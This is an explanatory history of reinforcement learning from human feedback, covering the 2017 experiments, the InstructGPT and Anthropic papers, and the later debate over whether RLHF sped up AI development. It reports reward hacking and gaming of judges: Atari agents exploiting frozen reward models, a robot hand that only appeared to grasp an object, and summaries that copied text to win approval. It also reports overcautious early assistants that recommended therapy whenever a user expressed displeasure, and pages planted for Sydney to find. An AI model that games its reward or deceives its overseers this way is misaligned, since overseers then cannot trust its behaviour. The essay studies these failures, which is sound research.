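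All the labels in this test were synthetic and agreed perfectly with the true reward, so labeling errors did not cause the failure. Leike and colleagues explain that the agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops, and the reward model must then predict rewards in situations with no labels. When a prediction is too high, the agent learns to seek out that situation. In Pong, an agent early in training loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably taught the reward model a lot about losing points and very little about winning them.

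Fitting the reward model reduces its average error on the clips that people compared. Training the policy to maximise predicted reward then tends to lead it to the behaviours whose reward the model overestimates most. Those overestimates can be large even when the average error on the compared clips is small, which is one reason RLHF has no worst-case guarantee.

An agent can also play well with a flawed reward model. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful Atari runs, froze them and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three of the nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agents did much worse than the originals. They exploited flaws in the reward models, and their predicted reward rose while their true score collapsed.

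McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found the same problem with a simulated running robot. When they trained the original agent for longer between rounds of labelling, it performed better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward model performed worse. They suspect that most of the clips then showed good running, so the reward model gave little guidance to an untrained agent. In a simple two-room environment, averaging five reward models solved the problem, because a single network was more likely than the average to give a very high score to a place the original agent had hardly visited.

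Testing the reward model on comparisons it has not seen does not help much either. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), reward models fitted to 52,326 comparisons predicted new ones accurately, but the policies trained on them earned very little true reward. The reward models assigned higher reward to these policies than to policies trained on the true reward. A frozen reward model can be good enough if its data happen to cover what matters. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports cases where a frozen model was good enough, and a small test environment where the agent exploited the model and the agent's performance collapsed.

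The remedy in 2017 was to keep collecting human feedback throughout training. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when no new feedback was added. When people kept judging clips, they could mark down an exploit as soon as it made up a significant part of the agent's behaviour. This works well for common failures but much less well for rare ones. A full Atari run contains about two million clips, of which the judges see 11,000. If the program picks clips at random, a bad behaviour that occurs 20 times during training has only about a 10% chance of reaching a judge. Picking clips on which the ensemble's networks disagree improves the odds only if the networks happen to disagree about that behaviour.

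Even with continuing feedback, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the agent's true score fall for a while as its predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Such a lapse does not matter in a video game, because the game starts again and the judges' next choices correct the agent. Christiano thought continual retraining was enough in low-stakes cases like this. No action in these simulators could do irreversible harm, so the experiments could not show what happens when an agent's mistakes are irreversible.

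### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's announcement describes another failure, which the paper leaves out. A simulated hand hovered in front of an object and only appeared to grasp it, and the judges were sometimes fooled into approving.

More labels of the same kind would not have helped. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) treat the value of a behaviour as a sum over its features, each weighted by how strongly it is present and how much the person cares about it. The person's feedback is the same sum, but over the features the person believes are present. Suppose that only grasping the object matters, and that it is worth 1. The hovering hand then has a true value of 0, but a fooled judge's feedback is 1. A reward model that predicts this feedback perfectly is wrong about the value, and more data from the same judge only make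 it more confident.

In Pong, by contrast, the judge was always right and the reward model failed where it had no data. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) also distinguishes between reward models that learn from inaccurate human feedback and reward models that generalise poorly. A worst-case guarantee would have to cover both problems. Even a proof that a reward model matched its judges on every possible input would not rule out a robot hand that only appears to grasp an object.

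In a simulator, anyone can check the judges' answers against the actual positions of the hand and the object. The team added thick white lines to show depth, but this fix depended on somebody knowing that the judges were wrong and what they needed to see.

Lang and Forré propose a more general fix. If developers knew that a judge believed the hand had grasped the object, they could attribute the judge's approval to grasping and train the robot to grasp. This requires a good model of what the judge believes. Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained AI models might help supply one, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test this.

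## 2018 to 2022: human feedback applied to language models

Christiano wanted to try human feedback on language models soon after the 2017 experiments. That year, he and Alec Radford, who played a leading role in OpenAI's GPT models, built a prototype with an older type of network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in mid-2017, started a larger team in 2018. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the team's first results.

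Researchers gave both safety and capability reasons for choosing language. On the safety side, Christiano and Irving had in mind harder alignment schemes in which AI systems help people judge difficult work, and language suited these schemes because people use it to exchange complicated ideas. On the capability side, training a model to imitate human text does not correct the mistakes it makes when writing on its own, and automatic measures of quality were poor substitutes for human judgment.

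The team used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. In two tasks the model continued an excerpt from a book, and labellers picked the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. In the other two tasks it summarised Reddit posts and news articles.

Training only for a high score did not work. In a trial scored by an automatic sentiment classifier, the policy learned to write strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", so the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The later papers from OpenAI and Anthropic kept this penalty, and it determines what RLHF can and cannot do about bad outputs.

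### What the training maximises

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes the output y, π₀(y) the probability that the starting model writes it, and r(y) the reward model's score. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the policy's outputs. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) over the outputs the policy writes. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise, and it is large if the policy often writes things that the starting model would hardly ever write. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

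The best possible policy has a simple formula. Define a new distribution

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Putting this into the objective in place of r(y) gives

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so J is largest when π equals π\*. The optimal policy therefore gives each y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β), the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

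Suppose β is 1 and the model can give only two answers to a prompt, a good one and a bad one. If the reward model scores the bad answer 5 points lower, training divides the odds of the bad answer by exp(5), or about 148. If the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points higher, training multiplies the odds by the same factor.

| Probability of the bad answer before training | Its score compared with the good answer | Probability at the optimum |
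|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 lower | about 7 in 10 million |
| 1 in 2 | 5 lower | about 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 higher | about 1.5% |
| 1 in 2 | 5 higher | 99.3% |

RLHF makes bad outputs rarer when the reward model scores them correctly, but it never rules them out. It weights the starting model's outputs by the exponential of a finite score, which is always above zero, so anything the starting model might write keeps some probability. The average failure rate can be very low even if there are prompts on which the starting model gives the bad answer half the time. If training reduced that rate to about 1 in 150, anyone who found such a prompt and tried it 150 times would have about a 63% chance of getting the bad answer at least once, even though the reward model had scored it correctly.

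Lowering β does not solve the problem. At a β of 0.5, a gap of 5 points changes the odds by a factor of about 22,000. The bad answer becomes much rarer where the reward model is right, but almost certain on the even-odds prompt where it is wrong.

Actual training also falls short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues compared their policies with the formula in the sentiment trial and found a significant gap after two million training continuations, which mostly closed with longer training. A policy also has to generalise to prompts not seen in training, and the formula does not guarantee that it will do so correctly.

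### Cheerful sentences and copied summaries

The two style tasks needed little feedback. When the new model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 comparisons did not improve these results. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained on the sentiment classifier's scores 77% of the time.

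Training the model to summarize took up to 60,000 labels, and the results looked even better at first. Labellers preferred the RLHF model's summaries to a supervised model's 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 80% of the time for news. They also preferred the RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones, 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news.

But the RLHF model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. A baseline that copies the first three sentences of the text beat it in 55% of the Reddit comparisons and 60% of the news comparisons. Copying kept the summaries mostly accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each type from each model. For Reddit, 26 of the RLHF model's summaries were accurate, compared with 8 of the supervised model's. For news, the counts were 29 and 19. The supervised model paraphrased badly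 and mixed up names.

Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the labellers were favouring summaries that copied the text as a shortcut, because copying is quick to check and copied sentences are usually true. The instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. When choosing the best of four outputs, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labellers only about 40% of the time. Oversight failed on a task that any careful reader can judge, and the high preference scores did not reveal this because similar labellers, with the same instructions, supplied both the training data and the evaluation.

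### The sign error

During one of the sentiment runs, a code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the reward model scored lowest. This would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy kept writing natural language. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

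The reward model had learned correctly in this case, since it could identify the text that the labellers most disliked. In the formula for the optimum, the bug replaces exp(r/β) with exp(−r/β), which raises the probability of the worst outputs by the same factor by which ordinary training would have lowered it. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving every labeller a way to halt training, like the cord that workers in Toyota's factories pull to stop the production line.

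### Summaries with better labels

The next project, which Christiano led, tried to fix the labelling. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their labellers in detail, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often labellers and researchers agreed. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of choices between two summaries, slightly above the 73% agreement among researchers.

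Stiennon and colleagues also stopped collecting labels continuously during training. The 2017 experiments had shown that a reward model needs fresh comparisons, and Ziegler and colleagues had found the same for summaries, though their evidence was noisy. But continuous collection had made the software hard to debug and bad labelling hard to catch. Stiennon and colleagues instead sent out large batches of comparisons, retrained the models on everything collected so far, and repeated the process. They gathered about 65,000 comparisons in all.

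The new models were similar to GPT-3 but smaller, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers compared their summaries of Reddit posts with those the posts' authors had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

Labellers tend to prefer longer summaries, which cover more, and the RLHF models wrote longer ones. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and supervised fine-tuning at 6.7 billion parameters. After they corrected for length, labellers still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the original authors' summaries about 65% of the time. The reward model was also biased towards length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, whereas human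 judges preferred it 76% of the time.

The RLHF model kept its advantage on news articles, though it had not trained on news summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter version summarised them almost as well as a same-size model fine-tuned for the task, and in about half as many words. The team checked whether copying could explain the improvement this time and found that it could not. However, the policy got worse when the team trained it too hard against a fixed reward model, an early case of overoptimisation in language models.

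The two methods learned from different people, which weakens the comparison. The supervised model imitated Reddit users' summaries, good or bad, while the RLHF model learned from the judgments of carefully trained labellers. Paying those labellers to write good summaries for the supervised model to imitate would have made the test fairer, but Stiennon and colleagues could not afford it because collecting the comparisons had already taken thousands of hours of labelling. Training the larger policy took another 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running 320 graphics processors for one day. In 2020 RLHF clearly produced better summaries, but nobody had shown that it was the best use of the money.

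### InstructGPT and its two comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from a single task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Most of their prompts came from people trying out an earlier version of the model on OpenAI's website. Requests to write something made up 46% of the prompts, and requests for summaries only 4%. The supervised stage used example answers to about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

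The best-known result for this method, which critics had thought impractical, is that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. For these requests, training on human data improved the answers more than making the model over 100 times larger did.

The comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3 combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, because GPT-3 had seen neither the example answers nor the rankings. It therefore does not measure the advantage of RLHF over supervised fine-tuning. GPT-3 also merely continues text, whereas InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions, and a better prompt removes some of that difference. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt began with well-chosen examples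 of instructions and answers.

Ouyang and colleagues also compared the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained with RLHF, to a model of the same size trained only to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 73% of the time, give or take two percentage points. Chance would give 50%, so RLHF improved the answers substantially, but labellers preferred the simpler method's answer in about a quarter of cases.

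Even the 73% reflects additional data as well as a different method, because InstructGPT learned from the rankings in addition to the example answers. Ouyang and colleagues did not test whether the supervised model would have matched InstructGPT if the labellers had spent the same time writing more examples. They did rule out that the model had merely learned the tastes of its own labellers, because a separate group who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those labellers did.

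On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When instructed to be respectful, it wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that instruction there was no clear difference. When instructed to be as biased and offensive as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3. The labellers had put helpfulness to the user first during training, and the model became better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

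### How InstructGPT reduced its alignment tax

RLHF initially made GPT-3 worse on several standard tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues treated as an alignment tax. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four tests: questions about a passage (SQuAD), questions that require reasoning or arithmetic about a passage (DROP), translation from French to English, and choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag). Higher scores are better. Each cell gives the score without examples in the prompt, then the score with examples.

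| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.3 / 69.8 | 57.7 / 65.9 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 / 35.3 | 15.8 / 35.9 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| Translation | 38.9 / 39.9 | 36.9 / 35.1 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 / 79.1 | 75.3 / 74.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |

To help the policy retain what it had learned before, the team paired each RLHF update with an update on ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data, which raised the probability that the policy gave to that text. This adds a third term to the objective, γ × E[log π(x)], where x is a piece of the original text and γ sets the term's weight. The published InstructGPT models all include this term.

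With examples in the prompt, the mixture restored the SQuAD score to GPT-3's level and recovered most of the loss on DROP and translation. The HellaSwag score ended up above GPT-3's. Labellers liked the answers about as much as before, so the mixture largely preserved the quality that RLHF was meant to improve.

The mixture recovered a much smaller share of the loss without examples in the prompt. On DROP, RLHF had lost 14 points and the mixture recovered only two. Most of that loss came during supervised fine-tuning, which had already lost nearly 12 points, whereas on SQuAD and translation most of it came during the reinforcement learning stage.

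Ouyang and colleagues also tried strengthening the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy close to the starting model. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 as the reference, they raised the penalty coefficient β to 100 times its usual value. The reward fell sharply and the test scores still did not recover, probably because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to the training prompts. A policy can stay close to GPT-3 on those answers and still lose skills the prompts rarely require, whereas the original training text covers a much wider range of skills.

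The alignment tax also depends on how long training lasts. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's but later fell slightly below them, even with pretraining text in the mixture. They warned that this text could also bring back some of the bad behaviour it contains.

The InstructGPT paper still described its results as "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique". Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, which supports that view, although it took about 12 times as much as training the supervised model alone. The cost of human labels was also becoming less of an obstacle. Policies with 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters all used 6-billion-parameter reward models, so the human effort did not have to grow in proportion to the size of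 the policy. Christiano's 2017 definition of competitive required the relative overhead to shrink as systems grew, and the overhead from labelling, at least, now appeared to do so.

### Why Anthropic reported a gain

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, reported that large models might have no alignment tax, meaning that training on human feedback might not reduce their performance on other tasks. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Labellers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked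 the more harmful reply, which the reward model learned to score lower.

Bai and colleagues mainly compared their RLHF models with a model trained to behave as if its prompt always contained examples of a good assistant at work. Anthropic's labellers clearly preferred the RLHF models. Bai and colleagues did not test RLHF against a model trained to imitate labellers' example answers, so their results provide little evidence on how RLHF compares with the kind of supervised fine-tuning that OpenAI used.

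On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, RLHF made the small models considerably worse. But when the prompt contained no examples, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on every test except one of trivia questions. They did about as well as before when the prompt included examples. Bai and colleagues called the improvement an "alignment bonus" and estimated that the loss in performance disappears at roughly 10 billion parameters.

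Their explanation was that large models can learn new behaviour without losing old skills. Earlier research had found that bigger networks learn more from each example during fine-tuning and forget less. On this view, behaving as a helpful assistant is one more skill that a large model has room for. RLHF may also teach a model to work out from the question alone what kind of answer to give, which an example in the prompt would otherwise show it. This would explain why the gain disappeared once the prompt contained examples.

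RLHF had a similar effect on programming. Anthropic took models already trained on Python code and applied RLHF using conversations that contained almost no programming. The large models then solved more programming problems, and the small models solved fewer. However, a well-chosen prompt improved the original 52-billion-parameter code model slightly more than RLHF did, so RLHF probably helped the model use abilities it already had.

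The difference between large and small models also has less flattering explanations. Nearly all the comparisons came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models were trained on few replies like those of the small models. The tests also listed the possible answers in the prompt, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

Model size cannot fully explain why OpenAI's and Anthropic's results differed, because even OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model scored worse on some tests after RLHF. The two companies mostly used different tests. OpenAI's largest losses were in translation and in answering questions about a passage, neither of which was among Anthropic's main tests. Both used HellaSwag, where RLHF without pretraining text mixed in lowered OpenAI's score but raised the scores of Anthropic's large models. The companies' starting models, labels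 and training settings also differed, and no experiment separated the effects of these factors. These results suggest that RLHF need not lower a large model's scores much on standard tests, but that developers have to measure the effect for each model.

The bonus also leaves out a loss of helpfulness from harmlessness training, which those tests could not detect. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness ones, and vice versa. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this partly to their data, which showed the models what to avoid but rarely how to answer a harmful request well. Adding more helpfulness prompts during training reduced the problem, and larger reward models handled the conflict better. Even so, labellers judging only helpfulness preferred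 the models trained for helpfulness alone, and Bai and colleagues thought that caution might slightly reduce performance.

Labellers also preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 56% of the time. Bai and colleagues cautioned against giving this result much weight, since many of the writers' questions were easy and unrealistic. In one example, the model made mistakes about the origin of the word "gaol" that most readers would miss without looking it up. The researchers concluded that human feedback no longer penalises errors properly once they become subtle enough.

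By 2022 the developers were stating the method's limits in their main papers, whereas the 2017 paper had not discussed its limits with rare failures. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that improving current models did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Bai and colleagues said they had studied average behaviour and had not tried to eliminate bad behaviour in the worst case. They suggested that punishing bad outputs more heavily might help, but did not try it. They also called their method a "baseline" for exploring techniques aimed at more advanced systems and more speculative failures, and proposed comparing new techniques with it.

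## 2022 to 2026: how far RLHF sped up AI development

Seven months after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and safety researchers began to argue about whether RLHF had brought dangerous AI closer. In December 2022 Shlegeris thought it quite plausible that work on RLHF had noticeably sped up the arrival of AGI. He thought this was probably bad, though he was less sure than most LessWrong commenters. He suggested that anyone making RLHF more efficient should do so privately, or at least not promote the results to attract funding.

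The argument is about how AI development would have differed without RLHF. RLHF may have made language models good enough to sell, which brought in money and competitors. Years earlier, it may have given safety researchers at OpenAI a reason to train larger language models that could learn from human feedback. Most of the early argument was about ChatGPT, but Christiano considers the charge about training larger models more serious.

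Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) revived the dispute with a history of how safety researchers helped advance AI at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Ngo worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, so some of the history is first-hand, but much of it rests on his memory and on what colleagues told him.

### Habryka's $10 billion

In January 2023, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought imitating good examples worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. He also expected safety research to contribute little to overall progress, because few people did it and they were not trying to speed it up.

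Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by this. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and he saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and he estimated that together these effects added about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. He had been warning people for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. As he remembered it, Christiano had thought a large effect unlikely, because if RLHF mattered that much, people interested only in capabilities would already have been working on it.

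Christiano replied that other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users and made it far easier to try than its earlier models, which were tools for developers. Most people also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or how good GPT-3 already was, so ChatGPT came as a shock. He believed a chatbot trained by supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

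He also found the $10 billion unreasonable until Habryka explained how much spending he was counting as AI investment. Habryka guessed that the total for 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to startups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He also guessed that the total varies by about half from year to year, and that half of that variation is due to the success of particular products. On these guesses, product success accounts for $50 billion to $125 billion of variation, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20% of that. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

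Another commenter thought the total was inflated. At $300,000 a year in salary and twice that in equipment per person, $50 billion would pay for about 55,000 people at a single company, when the big technology companies each employed only 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the major companies would spend $50 billion combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups gives $150 billion, and $10 billion would be nearly 7% of that.

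Christiano also objected more generally that if ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion, so should the existence of OpenAI, the invention of the transformer, Google's decisions about its own models and many other things, and the total credit would far exceed the variation to be explained. He later pointed out a flaw in this argument. The variances of independent causes add up, and a variance is the square of a typical effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, there is room for 100 independent causes of $10 billion each (100 × 10² = 100²).

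### From dollars to weeks

The two men roughly agreed about the money once they were using the same total. Ten billion dollars is 2% of $500 billion and 5% of $200 billion, and Christiano was happy to accept an increase of that size.

If progress is proportional to spending, a year with 2 to 5% more money produces an extra 2 to 5% of a year's progress, or 1 to 2.6 weeks. But extra money tends to have diminishing returns. If progress grows with the square root of spending, the gain falls to between half a week and 1.3 weeks. Christiano guessed that the gain was less than a week if the increase lasted a single year, and one to two weeks if it affected total investment more broadly.

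Habryka thought this money would do more harm than the average dollar spent on AI, perhaps three to five times as much, because much of it would go directly towards building AGI. That raises the estimated speed-up from 1 to 2 weeks to 3 to 10 weeks. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and thought higher spending in one year would lead to higher spending later. His overall estimate was 8 to 16 weeks.

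| Who made the estimate | What it leaves out of history | How much later powerful AI would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Habryka | ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Christiano, later | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017 to 2020 | A few days |

Christiano added the last estimate in a footnote long after the original exchange. His wild guess was that he had been one of the 100 people who sped up AI the most in those years, though not one of the top ten, and that he had increased the rate of progress by a few tenths of a percent. An increase of three tenths of a percent over four years amounts to about four days of extra progress.

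These numbers are guesses, and they measure different things. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks is for ChatGPT as a whole. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so his estimate for RLHF alone would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano would give RLHF only a small part of his estimate of 1 to 4 weeks, since he thought a supervised chatbot would have done about as well.

Habryka worried less about the weeks of acceleration than about the number of companies involved. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leading labs at the time, and expected regulation to be much harder once both were committed to AI. A reader replied that very large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't.

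### Would supervised fine-tuning have been enough?

Two of OpenAI's models for developers come close to a direct test of RLHF's effect. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, also thinks reinforcement learning improved the models, though "not groundbreakingly". A user who had tried to hold interesting conversations with text-davinci-002 disagreed, because they had found ChatGPT far better on the day it came out. But ChatGPT was trained for conversation and seemed to remember more of what the user had said, so RLHF may not explain the difference.

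The older model had also learned from human judgments, since it was trained partly on its own outputs that OpenAI's labellers had given top marks. Without reinforcement learning, OpenAI could still have paid people to rate answers and trained on the best ones. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about reinforcement learning than about human feedback in general.

Gao's other evidence is that a version of GPT-3.5 that followed instructions was already available to developers and caused no comparable excitement. He concludes that ChatGPT took off because its interface was easier to use. But the version that had been available for months was trained with supervised learning, without RLHF. OpenAI released the RLHF version, text-davinci-003, only days before ChatGPT, too late to see whether it would have attracted attention without a chat page. The earlier model lacked both RLHF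 and a simple, free interface, so its reception is not enough to tell which of the two mattered.

Ngo relies on the InstructGPT finding that labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. He mistakenly adds in brackets that GPT-3 had received supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because a chart in the InstructGPT paper compares all the other models with the largest supervised model. The result that bears on Christiano's claim is the 73% preference for RLHF over supervised fine-tuning in models of equal size. This is a clear advantage, but far from the hundredfold difference in size that Ngo had in mind.

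Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggested to Ngo that even the hundredfold figure was inflated because the policy had been trained to please the labellers who judged it. Ngo at first thought this made little difference, but conceded under questioning that it might lower the figure substantially. InstructGPT's separate group of labellers gave similar verdicts, which partly answers Barnes's concern. Ngo added that he wasn't confident about what would have happened without RLHF. He was bothered that Christiano had helped produce a striking result about the method's benefits and then left it out of an analysis of those benefits.

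Habryka and Ngo also point to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Habryka treated it as a trial of the best available alternative to RLHF and concluded that this alternative could not support a product. In 2026 Ngo repeated that Sydney had no RLHF and that its "fairly unhinged outputs" suggest RLHF was what made ChatGPT pleasant to use.

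Sydney's training is too uncertain to support this. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, but Habryka's belief that it had no RLHF came from an inference by the writer Gwern Branwen. Another participant in the exchange accepted the inference and thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF. Habryka agreed that poor data might be the explanation but doubted it, and he offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave Sydney with much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

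Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find. Microsoft's first response to the bad publicity was to limit conversations to five turns. Christiano had said that crude fixes like this were available, but this one made the chatbot less useful.

One commenter concluded from Sydney that tests on ordinary prompts measure average performance, while a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about the worst things hostile users can make it write. The point also applies to the other comparisons, since two models with similar average scores may differ greatly in their worst outputs. If RLHF's main benefit was fewer embarrassing answers, it could have mattered more to the business than the modest gap between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 suggests. Nobody in the exchange had measurements of this.

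### Would somebody else have built it?

Christiano expected that if RLHF became commercially important, people with commercial motives would build it even if he didn't. He built it early to clear the way for his harder schemes, and because he hoped companies would adopt a method whose reward they could change instead of a collection of hacks. He noted that ChatGPT came from a team led by John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success and would probably have built RLHF or something equally good anyway.

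Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent example, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this, since he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka would have found it more convincing if organisations with no connection to Christiano had set up RLHF teams. He said none had done so in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI. The interval was actually about two and a half years, which helps his case.

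According to Ngo's history, Schulman was working in 2021 on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. This persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because OpenAI kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training but dropped the unreliable browsing. In a reply, Gao recalls telling everyone involved at the time that the honesty argument was bad.

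DeepMind had an RLHF chatbot, Sparrow, before ChatGPT came out. Habryka overlooked it, but Sparrow is not an independent example either, because Geoffrey Irving, who led it, had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models. Ngo recalls that the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed it would need some kind of body, so they trained agents in virtual worlds and paid little attention to GPT-2. Ngo quotes Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which says Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he urged them to do better. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and Sparrow followed.

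Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected Sparrow to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy". Looking back, he said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". But he was comparing RLHF with "raw networks", so his remark does not settle whether supervised fine-tuning would have been enough.

Anthropic could probably have released a chatbot first. According to a comment under Ngo's post, Amodei has said in an interview that the company had a usable version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of speeding up the race. This suggests that OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT made a difference, even though a rival already had the technology.

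Ngo argues that the overlap between these teams reflects "a colossal coordination failure". People at each company justified their work by saying that someone else would do it anyway, but that someone was most likely another group of safety researchers using the same excuse. His point exposes a gap in Christiano's estimate of a few days. If three teams are all close to building something, removing any one of them causes hardly any delay, but removing all three could cause a long one, so adding up the individual effects would miss most of the combined effect.

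Outside this circle, Google had built a working chatbot, LaMDA, without RLHF. Gao says several groups published methods for training models to follow instructions at about the same time as InstructGPT, and he considers the idea obvious to anyone who wants to sell a language model. None of these groups had released a free chatbot to the public, but their work makes it hard to believe that commercial chatbots would otherwise have arrived years later.

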